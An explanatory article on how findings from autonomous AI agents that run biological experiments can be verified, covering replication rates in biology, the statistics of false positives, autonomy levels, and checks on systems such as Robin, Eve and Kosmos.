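# Verifying the results of autonomous AI agents that run biological experiments

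## What do these agents do, and what does it mean to verify their results?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps using software or instruments. Biologists use agents to search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data, and a few laboratories let them direct the robots that handle the samples. Verifying an agent's finding means checking whether it is true. In biology that takes several checks, because a finding depends on cells, instruments, code and interpretation, and any one of these can be wrong even when the others are sound.

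### One experiment, from question to claim

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes a protocol for testing whether a drug makes cultured cells take up more debris. This matters for the retina, where one layer of cells clears away waste from the light-sensing cells and does so poorly in some kinds of blindness. Most of the protocol is wet-lab work, which is done on physical samples such as cells, rather than computational ("dry") work on data.

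The experimenter grows human retinal cells in a plastic plate with 96 small wells, 10,000 cells to a well, and leaves them for a week after they have covered the bottom. Some wells then get the drug for an hour. Next, the experimenter adds tiny beads that stand in for debris and light up only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later, the cells pass one by one through a flow cytometer, which measures how brightly each one glows. This is an assay, a standard laboratory procedure that measures one property of a sample.

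A bright reading means little without controls, which are samples with a known outcome, run alongside the others to show that the assay works. The drug arrives dissolved in a solvent, so some wells get the solvent without the drug. Others get cells but no beads, which shows how much the cells glow by themselves, and a few get beads but no cells. A careful laboratory would also test a drug already known to raise uptake. If that drug has no effect either, the assay is broken, and the new drug's lack of effect is uninformative.

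The experiment's design also has to specify how many times to repeat it. Four drug wells and four solvent wells filled from a single flask of cells are technical replicates. They are repeat measurements on the same biological material, so they show how much the pipetting and the machine vary. Biological replicates are cultures grown independently (on a stricter view, cells from different donors), and they show how much the biology varies. The cytometer records thousands of cells per well, and counting each cell as a separate data point makes the effect look very certain even though nobody has tried the drug on a second culture.

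The usual summary of the evidence is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug does nothing. Suppose four of eight independent cultures are chosen at random to receive the drug. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose them, and only one selects the four brightest cultures. So if the drug does nothing, the probability that every treated culture is brighter than every untreated one is 1/70, or about 0.014. If the opposite result, with every treated culture dimmer than every untreated one, would also have counted as a finding, p is 2/70, or about 0.029. Biologists conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant. With three cultures in each group, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the two-sided version of this test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however well the drug works.

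The probability that the drug is useless depends partly on how likely the drug was to work before anyone tested it, so a p-value alone doesn't give that probability.

Last, someone writes the claim, which tends to become broader with each restatement. For example, "treated wells glowed twice as brightly" might become "the drug doubles uptake" and then "the drug may treat blindness".

People, agents and robots are suited to different parts of this sequence. Robin, the system described in Ghareeb and colleagues' paper, is a set of cooperating agents from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse. Its division of labour is fairly typical.

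| Step | Who can do it | Who did it in the Robin study |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the disease | Usually a person | People |
| Propose an assay and candidate drugs | Person or agent | Agent |
| Decide which drugs to test | Person or agent | People, from the agent's ranking |
| Grow the cells, add drug and beads | Person or robot | People |
| Run the cytometer | Person or robot | People |
| Analyse the data | Person or agent | Agent, with people writing the instructions and running a second analysis |
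| Propose the next experiment | Person or agent | Agent |

### What "autonomous" covers

Some agents only propose hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and criticises hypotheses that laboratories then test separately. Other agents analyse data. Robin does this in part of its work, and Kosmos does it with existing datasets. A smaller group directs instruments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that OpenAI connected an agent to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, where the agent worked through several rounds of experiments on making proteins without living cells.

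Whether a laboratory is autonomous depends on who makes the decisions between one experiment and the next, so robots alone do not make it autonomous. Commercial "cloud labs" run experiments by remote control, but they carry out a human operator's instructions, a distinction that *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* drew in 2019. When the results of one experiment determine the next with little or no human decision, the cycle is called a closed loop.

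*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts systems into six levels by how much people intervene. At level 0 the AI is an ordinary calculating tool, and at level 1 it does one bounded task. A level 2 system links several tasks but needs people to select, approve or carry information between them. A level 3 system runs in a closed loop, but people fix the question and the set of possible experiments beforehand. A level 4 system runs a research programme within a broad domain, and a level 5 system finds important problems for itself. The scale measures only independence, and King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces rubbish.

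Robin looks like level 2 on this scale, since people chose the drugs from its list and uploaded the data afterwards. It also produced experimental outlines rather than protocols precise enough to follow directly. Yet in the same abstract, Ghareeb and colleagues called Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a candidate treatment and described the approach as "semi-autonomous". The two phrases are consistent if autonomy refers to what they call the key intellectual steps and excludes the bench work. That use of the word is defensible, but the distinction gets lost when others describe Robin. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, credits Robin with "experimental execution", while the comparison of systems in *The more you automate, the less you see* does not.

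*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test: an agent is physically autonomous only if it designs or adapts an experiment, executes it, and uses the feedback without a human decision in between. Few systems would pass. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that people had chosen the problems and run the physical experiments for Co-Scientist, Robin and the Virtual Lab (a team of agents that designs antibody fragments). The developers may not want full autonomy. According to Nature Asia, the Co-Scientist and Robin teams both stress that a scientist stays in the loop.

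Part of the reason is that manual lab work is hard to automate. *BioAgent* (2026) describes a two-armed laboratory robot that completed a 20-step task 66% of the time and a 31-step task 58% of the time. If the failures were independent, each step worked about 98% of the time, so even a low failure rate per step makes long tasks unreliable. In the work behind Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, agents now direct a liquid-handling robot, but scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot, as 张 (2026) reported in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

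### Adam, Eve and their successors

The early systems did more of their own bench work than most recent ones. King's group built Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam's software stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them on laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) reports that technicians only had to add supplies and remove waste. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles of experiment and revision.

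Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, writing in July 2026, knew of no verified case in which an agent had made a genuinely new discovery and validated it end to end with its own experiments. This perhaps contradicts King less than it seems to, because, as *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out, people confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. How much that matters depends on what "validated" means.

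Eve searched for drugs. The same group commissioned it in early 2009, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Eve tested a random part of its compound library, retested the promising compounds with repeats and at several doses, and fitted a statistical model that predicted a compound's activity from its structure. It then used the model to choose the next 64 compounds. Eve could not synthesise new compounds, so it drew untested ones from its library. People prepared the yeast for its assays outside the system. The group's claim that Eve's method was cheaper than ordinary screening rested on a simulation that used existing assay results in place of new experiments.

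Adam and Eve each worked in a narrow domain with purpose-built software. Language models made broader systems possible. In 2023 a chemistry system called Coscientist (unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist) connected a language model to web search, code and laboratory hardware. Biological systems followed in 2025 and 2026, including Robin, Co-Scientist, Kosmos and a yeast-research system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They cover far more of biology than Adam could, but most of them don't do the physical laboratory work themselves.

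### Five questions about a finding

Suppose an agent reports that the drug doubles debris uptake, p = 0.03. "Is that right?" breaks down into five questions.

1. Was it really measured? Somebody or something must have run the assay, and the number must come from that run.
2. Can it be reproduced? Another analyst with the same data and the same analysis should obtain the same result.
3. Is it robust? The result should survive other reasonable analyses of the same data.
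4. Does it replicate? A new experiment with new samples should give a consistent result.
5. Does the explanation follow? The evidence should support the stated reason for the effect, and not some other reason equally well.

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely, sometimes with their meanings swapped. This is a problem because a claim can pass one check and fail another.

The cytometer files may exist, with the right dates and wells, but rerunning the code may give a 1.3-fold rise instead of the reported figure. Perhaps the analyst dropped two awkward wells by hand and kept no record of it. In that case, the finding came from real measurements, but nobody can reproduce it.

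If the code returns exactly 2.0 every time, the result is reproducible, but it may not be robust. Before comparing wells, an analyst has to draw boundaries on a plot to exclude dead cells, clumps and fragments. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries vary between human scientists and may affect the conclusions. The result is not robust if slightly different boundaries, just as easy to defend, shrink the doubling to a 10% increase.

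Alternatively, every sensible analysis may show a doubling, but all the cells came from one flask, and the drug wells sat along the edge of the plate, where liquid evaporates faster. A second laboratory grows fresh cultures, shuffles the well positions and finds no effect. Reanalysis could not have exposed the fault, because it was already in the data.

Finally, suppose three laboratories all see the doubling. The claim that the drug increases uptake could still be false. The beads light up in acid, so a drug that made the digestive compartment more acidic would brighten them in every laboratory that ran the assay, even if the cells took in no more beads. Counting the beads under a microscope would help settle the question. The beads are also only a stand-in for real retinal debris. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers chose beads because they were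 available.

A yes to a later question does not guarantee a yes to the earlier ones. An agent could invent a number for a drug that works, and the claim would then replicate even though the agent never measured it. A laboratory could also lose the data from a sound experiment. An honest report may still be wrong, and a successful replication does not show that the original report was honest.

These checks also differ greatly in the time and resources they require. Reproducing a result or testing its robustness takes data, code and a computer. Replicating the debris experiment means growing cells for more than a week before adding the drug, and testing the explanation usually takes a different assay.

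### Why biology is harder to check than mathematics

In mathematics, a machine can do nearly all of this. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof written in a formal language, and it never needs a fresh sample. Software comes close because a set of tests runs in seconds, though the tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent progress on long-open mathematical problems to methods that generate huge numbers of candidates and check each at negligible cost. In biomedicine, according to the paper, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

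Ferreira da Silva and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a workflow was built and executed correctly, from validation, which checks whether its result matches physical reality. A computer can do much of the verification, but validation requires someone to measure something. Many other writers use "verification" for both.

Measurement gives biology an advantage over, say, essay writing, but it does not by itself verify an agent's claim. King observes that "nature is honest", meaning that cells do not try to mislead an experimenter. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes a related argument, that in a genuinely closed loop the physical experiment does the verifying, because the reading does not depend on how confident or fluent the agent is. This is true of the reading but not of the claim the agent bases on it, as the acidic compartments show. A negative reading is no more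 conclusive, because an apparent conflict between theory and observation may, as King notes, come from a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample.

Assays also make mistakes at some steady rate, which matters most when an agent can propose thousands of candidates. If 10 out of 10,000 compounds work, an assay that catches 90% of the working ones and wrongly passes 1% of the rest will flag 9 good compounds and about 100 useless ones, so roughly 92% of the hits are false. Williams and colleagues recommend retesting hits because false positives are hard to avoid when few compounds in a library work. A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave about 8 good compounds and 1 bad one. But the errors have to be independent. Repeating the same assay would not rule out a compound that passes because it glows by itself.

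## How often do biology findings fail to replicate, and what does a replication show?

Agents that search the literature for hypotheses start from published findings, and many published findings in biology fail to replicate when another laboratory repeats the experiment. The failure rates were measured on wet-lab work by human scientists, so they provide a baseline for comparison but don't show how reliable agents' findings are.

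### Measured replication rates

Over about ten years, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm published cancer findings before building drug programmes on them. Begley and Ellis gave the result in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (2012): the Amgen scientists confirmed the findings of 6 out of 53 landmark papers, or 11%. (Preclinical research is the work on cells and animals that comes before trials in people.)

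Amgen's figure is probably too pessimistic for biology in general. The company chose papers that described something completely new, and its scientists also tried the findings in additional experimental models, which is a harder test than repeating the published experiment. But when a finding failed, they contacted the original authors, exchanged materials with them and occasionally repeated the work in the authors' own laboratory. At the drug company Bayer, about 25% of the published preclinical findings tested held up well enough for a project to continue. Amgen may have tested some of the same papers.

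Neither company released much detail, so outsiders could not see why findings had failed. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did similar work in public. Its organisers chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, hired independent laboratories, and had experts review each protocol and analysis plan before the work began. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, which tested 158 separate effects, since one experiment might test both whether a treatment shrinks tumours and whether it prolongs survival.

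*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the replication results with the originals. For positive effects that the original papers reported numerically, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. On a majority of five statistical criteria, 40% of positive effects and 80% of null effects (cases where the original experiment showed no meaningful difference) replicated, for a combined rate of 46%. Only 3 of 25 positive effects from animal experiments were statistically significant in the original direction when replicated, compared with 39 of 72 from other experiments. Errington and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the animal experiments' smaller original effects.

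The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative sampled biomedical research from Brazil instead of famous papers. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) reports that 56 laboratories ran 143 replications of 56 experiments. They used three common methods: a dye test for living cells, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. An independent committee accepted 96 of the replications as valid, and between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. Ovenden (2026), in *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab*, gives slightly different figures, which appear to be later, of 53 invalid replications and success rates of 20% to 44%. On either count, about a third of the replications were invalid and could not be used to assess the original findings.

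Measurements in the original Brazilian experiments also varied 60% less, relative to the average, than those in the replications. This difference is suspicious, and one possible reason for it is that some authors treated repeat measurements on a single culture as independent samples.

Results in narrower fields are no better. Errington and colleagues cite an effort to test more than 100 potential drugs that earlier research had reported to slow the nerve disease ALS. None had an effect in a mouse model. They also cite a programme on spinal cord injury in which 2 of 12 replications clearly supported the original. In genetics, *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, six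 replicated consistently.

None of these is a random sample of biology findings. Even in the cancer project, the most transparent, the organisers could not tell whether the experiments they completed were more or less likely to replicate than the ones they abandoned. It is safe to conclude that biology findings often fail to replicate, but not to give a single percentage for the whole field.

### Surveys of opinion

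In a 2016 Nature survey of 1,576 researchers, more than 70% said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. That is the share of researchers who have failed at least once, although people often quote such surveys as if they measured the share of experiments that fail to replicate. A researcher who repeated twenty experiments and failed once is counted in the 70%.

*Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey with 1,630 usable responses. Of the respondents, 72% agreed that biomedicine had a reproducibility crisis, though only 27% called it significant, and 47% had failed to replicate another team's study. Only 7% of the people invited took part, and those who care about the problem may have been more likely to answer. The survey is more useful on incentives, where 83% thought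 it would be harder to get funding for a replication than for a new study.

### Deciding whether a replication succeeded

Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, ask what it means to repeat a method and what counts as the same result. In the cancer project, whether a replication counted as the same result depended heavily on the test used. The table shows how the positive effects with numerical results fared. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with an experiment's data. A prediction interval is wider because it also allows for chance variation in the next experiment.

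| Test of success | Positive effects that passed |
|---|---|
| Replication points in the same direction | 79% |
| Original and replication data, pooled, are significant | 62% |
| Replication falls inside the original's prediction interval | 58% |
| Replication is significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| Replication falls inside the original's confidence interval | 43% |
| Original falls inside the replication's confidence interval | 18% |
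| Replication's effect is at least as large as the original's | 3% |

Some of these tests are much easier to pass than others. If every experiment had measured pure noise, half of the replications would still have pointed in the same direction as the originals. The tests based on the original's interval are easier to pass when the original was small and noisy, because its interval is then so wide that almost any replication will fall inside it. Pooling the data carries any exaggeration in the original into the combined estimate. On the last test, perfect agreement would have given about 50%, so 3% is strong evidence that the original papers overstated their effects. For the significance test, Errington and colleagues calculated that about 87% of the replications should have been significant if they were consistent with the originals, which is about twice the share that were significant.

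A replication may fail because the original result was a fluke, because the replication was too small or badly executed, or because conditions differed slightly between the two experiments and both results are right. Fewer than 31% of the researchers in Nature's survey thought that failure to reproduce a result means the result is probably wrong.

The third explanation is the hardest to assess, because two experiments always differ in something. A case from the cancer project shows how easily it can become an excuse. The replicators wanted to test whether a type of drug killed cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, but could not get all the cell lines used in the original study. Reviewers saw the substitutes in the protocol before the experiment and raised no concern. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers cited the different cells as a reason to label the result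 "inconclusive". *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the replicators refused that label but discussed the cells as a possible explanation that needed its own test. This seems right. The cells may well have mattered, but that is a new hypothesis, and someone has to test it before using it to defend the original finding.

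Being too strict can also do harm. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that picks out ideas worth testing in patients. They agree that preclinical research currently recommends many findings that don't replicate. But they point out that the project did not establish how well it detects real effects, and a laboratory that demands near-certainty at an early stage may discard treatments that work.

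### Why findings fail

Small samples can exaggerate real effects as well as miss them. In the retinal experiment, with four independent cultures in each group, a difference is significant on a standard t-test only if it is at least 1.7 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much cultures in the same group vary. If the drug's true effect is half a standard deviation, the experiment will usually miss it, and every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it more than threefold. A replication that measures the effect accurately will then look like a failure. In the cancer project, the median sample size behind an original positive effect was about eight.

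Selective publication makes this worse because chance overestimates are more likely to be published than null results. Errington and colleagues cite a comparison with registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. In these reports, 56% of the main results were negative, against 4% in ordinary articles from the same journals. Registered reports are most common in the behavioural sciences and neuroscience, so the gap in cell biology could be different. Selection also happens within a paper. Begley and Ellis found that when work failed to replicate, the researchers had often presented a single experiment that did not reflect their whole data set, and had not routinely analysed their data blind, meaning without knowing which samples had received the treatment. Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result adds to the problem.

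A replication with the correct cells may also fail because the original experiment used the wrong ones, which nobody could tell from the paper. If a few cells from a faster-growing line get into a flask, they can take it over, and the laboratory will then publish results about the wrong cancer. The cancer project's organisers therefore posted identity checks on the cell lines alongside their data.

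Differences in reagents (the antibodies, chemicals and DNA constructs that an experiment uses) can have the same effect, and the original reagent is often hard to get. The organisers asked for key materials for 136 experiments, and the original authors were willing to share them for 94. In one case, the authors were willing, but the legal agreement to transfer a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the replicators remade it themselves.

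The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the organisers to write a protocol without asking the authors. They left out details such as how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse or how long they had waited before taking a measurement. One author, when asked for specifics, replied that "a standard procedure was used". For 32% of the experiments, the authors were no help at all or did not reply.

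Even with a full protocol, about two-thirds of the experiments that the laboratories started needed changes along the way. In one, the researchers planned to give mice a drug once their tumours glowed brightly enough on a scan. The mice became ill but the glow never appeared, so the team had to select brighter tumour cells and work out new timings before it could test the drug. In another, the laboratory stopped because it could not get enough cancer cells to carry the necessary gene. The second case provides little evidence about the original claim, because the laboratory never tested it.

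### The chance that a significant result is true

One can calculate the probability that a statistically significant finding is true from the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power (the probability that the experiment detects an effect that exists), and the significance threshold. Some of these values have to be assumed. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous.

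Suppose biologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. They detect 80 of the true ones. Of the 900 false ones, 5% pass by chance, which is 45. So 80 of the 125 significant results are true, or 64%. If only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, experiments with the same power and threshold detect 8 of them and wrongly pass about 50 others, so only 14% of the significant results are true.

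If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, then:

chance that a significant result is true = (power × R) / (power × R + threshold)

A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the test's power divided by its significance threshold. With a power of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.05, that factor is 16. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a significant result raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. A successful independent replication with the same power and threshold multiplies the odds by 16 again. If only one hypothesis in 100 is true, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 0.16:1 (14%) after the first result and 2.6:1 (72%) after the replication.

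A failed replication multiplies the odds that an effect is real by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, because a true effect fails to reach significance 20% of the time and a false one 95% of the time.

| Share of hypotheses true at the start | After one significant result | After a successful replication | After a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.6% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% | 27% |
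| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% | 0.3% |

Whether a failed replication refutes the original finding depends largely on how plausible the finding was and how much statistical power the replication had. If a finding had a 64% chance of being true, a failed replication with 80% power lowers that chance to 27%, which seriously weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. With 20% power, a failure lowers it only to 60%, so the replicators have learned almost nothing.

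The calculation assumes that every hypothesis is either true or false, that all true hypotheses are equally easy to detect, and that errors are independent across experiments. The first assumption is crude, because "true" poorly describes an effect that is a seventh of its published size. In the cancer project, most effects were in the original direction but far smaller.

The figures so far also assume honest and complete reporting. Ioannidis adds a bias term, u, for the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as one anyway. If u is 10%, the 64% drops to 39% and the 14% drops to about 5%. Larger studies cannot fix this, because even with no chance errors, the probability that a finding is true could not exceed R/(R + u), which is 9% when one hypothesis in a hundred is true. An independent replication with a fixed analysis can do better because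 it need not share the original's bias.

Ioannidis's broader claim, that most published findings are false, is more contentious than the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they see "a degree of circularity" in the proof, because the model discounts the evidence from studies so heavily that no study could do much to change a sceptical starting assumption. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations accept any threshold, and that his examples range from a 0.1% chance of being true to 85%. The 85% is for a large randomised trial that began with even odds, so Goodman and Greenland have a point that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The dispute is mostly about the formula's inputs. Since nobody knows the share of true hypotheses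 or the amount of bias in most of biology, the formula is better for comparing situations than for estimating how much of a whole literature is false.

### What changes when agents test thousands of hypotheses

Testing more hypotheses does not by itself make each finding less reliable. If an agent tests 10,000 hypotheses and one in ten is true, 64% of its significant results will still be true. But good hypotheses tend to run out before easy ones do, and as the share of true hypotheses falls, so does the share of significant results that are true.

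Suppose a laboratory tests its 100 best ideas, and 10 are true. On average it gets 8 true findings and 4 or 5 false ones. An agent then extends the list to 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and gets 80 true findings and 495 false ones. The agent has found ten times as many real effects, which could be very valuable, but only 14% of its findings are true. Replicating all 575 would leave about 64 true findings and 25 false ones, and would lose 16 real effects.

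Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 while keeping power at 80% also helps, raising the 14% to 62%. This takes about 70% more samples per experiment, which often costs less than repeating every experiment. However, a stricter threshold reduces only false positives that arise by chance, so it would not reveal a mislabelled cell line.

Results are also less reliable when many copies of an agent, or many laboratories using similar agents, test the same hypothesis and people hear only about the successes. In ten independent tests of a false hypothesis, the probability of at least one significant result is 40%. A report that "an agent found an effect" then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 2.5, instead of 16 for a single test, and a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true rises only to 22%. Counting all the attempts corrects this. Moonesinghe and colleagues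 calculated that if at least three of ten studies are significant, each with 80% power, a hypothesis with initial odds of 1 to 10 has a 90% chance of being true. With initial odds of 1 to 10,000, the chance is still below 1%. Findings from an agent that screens a whole genome, where almost every candidate is false, therefore need much stronger confirmation than findings from one that tests a well-supported mechanism.

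### Designing a replication of an agent's finding

To test the claim that a drug doubles the amount of debris that retinal cells swallow, for example, replicators should first write down exactly which cells, dose, time after treatment, and size of increase they are testing.

They then need fresh cultures, preferably from several donors, and they should check the identity of the cells. They should also get a new batch of the drug, because the finding will fail to replicate if an impurity in the original batch caused the effect.

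Another laboratory should run the replication, with its own instruments and with staff who have no stake in the result. The original team can help fill in the protocol but should not decide which wells to exclude. The Brazilian project originally planned to repeat each experiment in at least three laboratories, according to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*. Using several laboratories makes it easier to distinguish a false finding from a temporary problem in one laboratory.

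Blinding is fairly simple in a plate experiment. Someone outside the team assigns drug and solvent to wells at random and keeps the key. Whoever handles the plate and analyses the data should see only codes, and so should any agent that does the analysis. Scientists have often skipped this basic precaution. The original papers reported blinding for none of the cancer project's 15 animal experiments, and randomisation for only one.

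Smaller effects take more samples to detect. Comparing two groups with 80% power at the 5% significance threshold takes roughly 16/d² independent samples per group, where d is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. An effect of one standard deviation takes about 16 cultures per group, and an effect half that size takes about 64.

The published effect is usually a bad choice for d, because published effects tend to be too large. The cancer project aimed for at least 80% power to detect the effect in the original paper. If the true effect is half as large, an experiment designed for exactly 80% power has only about 29%, and a failure would not show much. Some of the effects the project failed to replicate may be real but smaller than published. It is better to choose a sample size that can detect the smallest effect that would still matter (perhaps a 25% rise in uptake,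 if anything less would be no use as a treatment), so that a failure suggests the effect is too small to be useful.

Last, the replicators should decide how to analyze the data before they see any of it. They should write down how they will exclude dead cells, which test they will use, what the controls must show for the run to count, and what result would count as failure. Posting a date-stamped public copy stops anyone from adjusting the plan later. Critics, including the people behind the agent, should also say in advance whether they accept the experiment as a fair test, and the public copy commits them to that answer.

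### When a robot repeats its own run

An agent that controls a robot can repeat an experiment overnight, but the second run is a poor replication because it is likely to have the same faults as the first. If the robot's pipette delivers 10% too much drug, it will do so again. A bad batch of beads, a mislabelled flask, a layout that always puts the drug wells at the edge of the plate, or a mistake in the analysis code will also affect both runs. More repeats reduce random scatter but don't correct these errors, so they make the wrong answer look more precise.

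By this formula, a second success raises the probability that a finding is true from 14% to 72% only if a false result has a 5% chance of passing again. If a fifth of the false results came from a fault that recurs on every run, a false finding would have a 24% chance of passing again, and a second success would raise the probability to only 35%. If half of the false results came from such faults, the probability would rise to only 20%.

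Repeating a run on the same robot is still worthwhile because it is quick and catches flukes. A repeat can reveal a fault common to both runs only if it changes whatever might be causing it. The same robot can use new cells, new reagents and a rearranged plate, but a calibration error in the robot will probably go undetected until someone repeats the run on a different one.

### What replication costs, and whether robots make it cheaper

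The cancer project ultimately cost about $53,000 per experiment. At that price, replicating the 575 significant results in the example above would cost about $30 million. Each paper took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years. Bayer's efforts were faster, but Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up* reports that three or four scientists worked full time for up to a year on a project.

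The Brazilian project cost far less, at about $240,000 over seven years by Ovenden's estimate, or roughly $2,700 for each valid replication. It used common assays that many laboratories already knew how to run, and the total probably excludes the salaries of many of the people who did the work. Its results were due in 2021, but the project overran by several years.

Robots can speed up only part of a replication. The experiments took 90 of the 197 weeks in the cancer project. The other 107 weeks, about two years, went to designing protocols, getting information from authors, peer review, preparation, analysis and writing.

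The most direct test of automated replication used Eve, the drug-screening robot from King's group. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* that people will never replicate more than a small fraction of published results, so automation is the only feasible way to do more. Their software read 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted about 36,000 statements about how drugs change the activity of genes. They narrowed these to 74 and used Eve to test them in two types of breast cancer cell. Two teams ran slightly different protocols, months apart, in the same laboratory.

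For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a statistically significant change in at least one cell type. This criterion is lenient because the change did not have to be in the direction the paper reported, and with up to four tests per statement at a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce as many as 14 such results. Under stricter definitions that required the published direction, 22 statements replicated, but only six did so in the same cell type as in the original paper.

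The study also shows how an automated system can test the wrong claim. The software had extracted from a paper the claim that the drug etoposide raises the activity of the gene p53, but Eve's experiment showed a decrease. This would have looked like a simple failure to replicate if people had not read the paper and found that it concerned a variant form of the gene's product.

Eve could test 74 statements because one standard assay covered all of them. Roper and colleagues say that robots cannot yet repeat the full range of published experiments, partly because the protocols are incomplete and partly because software cannot extract enough detail from the text. Automation is therefore likely to save the most money on common assays that laboratories run in large numbers. For a one-off mouse study, setting up the robot could easily cost more than doing the work by hand.

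It is already normal to hire an outside laboratory to replicate a finding. The cancer project used commercial research firms because they had the right skills and no interest in the outcome, and *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research* (2017) considers extending the idea to robotic laboratories. Agents' findings might be easier than most to replicate this way. If an agent ran its experiment through a remote laboratory, the instructions already exist in a form that a machine can execute, so a second laboratory would not have to spend months asking the authors what they did. But the transfer is easiest between laboratories with the same robots, reagents and software, which are also the most likely to share a fault. A replication on different equipment will cost more to set up, but is probably worth the money for a finding that matters.

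## How have agents' findings held up when people checked them?

People have mostly checked agents' findings by reanalysing data, which takes only a computer and an expert's time. For a few systems, they have also run laboratory experiments, usually with the developers. The results are mixed. They are also easy to misread, because most of these checks are easier to pass than a replication would be.

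### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Kosmos is a data-analysis agent made by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. It runs analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in a report has a citation to either a paper or the code that produced it.

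Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of Kosmos using 102 statements from three of its reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists judged each statement supported or refuted. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to run their own analysis or search the literature. The percentages in the table are as published, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them.

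| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation that combines the two) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos's synthesis statements, which interpret the results and are what readers most want, were the least accurate, with 57.9% of 19 correct. Some of the errors may come from the analyses and published findings the statements rely on. If each synthesis relies on one analysis and one published finding, and errors in the two are independent, only about 70% of syntheses would be correct even with perfect reasoning. It is hard to tell from 19 statements whether Kosmos also reasons badly, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 77%, which includes 70%.

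Mitchener and colleagues describe 85.5% of Kosmos's data-analysis statements as reproducible. But the experts who checked them wrote their own analyses instead of rerunning Kosmos's, so the figure is closer to a measure of robustness. The experts may also have refuted some statements by mistake. They were independent, according to the paper, but the developers and their collaborators chose which reports to test.

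Nobody collected new samples to check Kosmos's findings, so its 79.4% is not comparable to the 46% replication rate from the cancer project and does not show that Kosmos is more reliable than cancer biologists.

An accuracy of 79.4% means that about one statement in five is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. If errors were independent, a conclusion that depended on five such statements would be sound about a third of the time.

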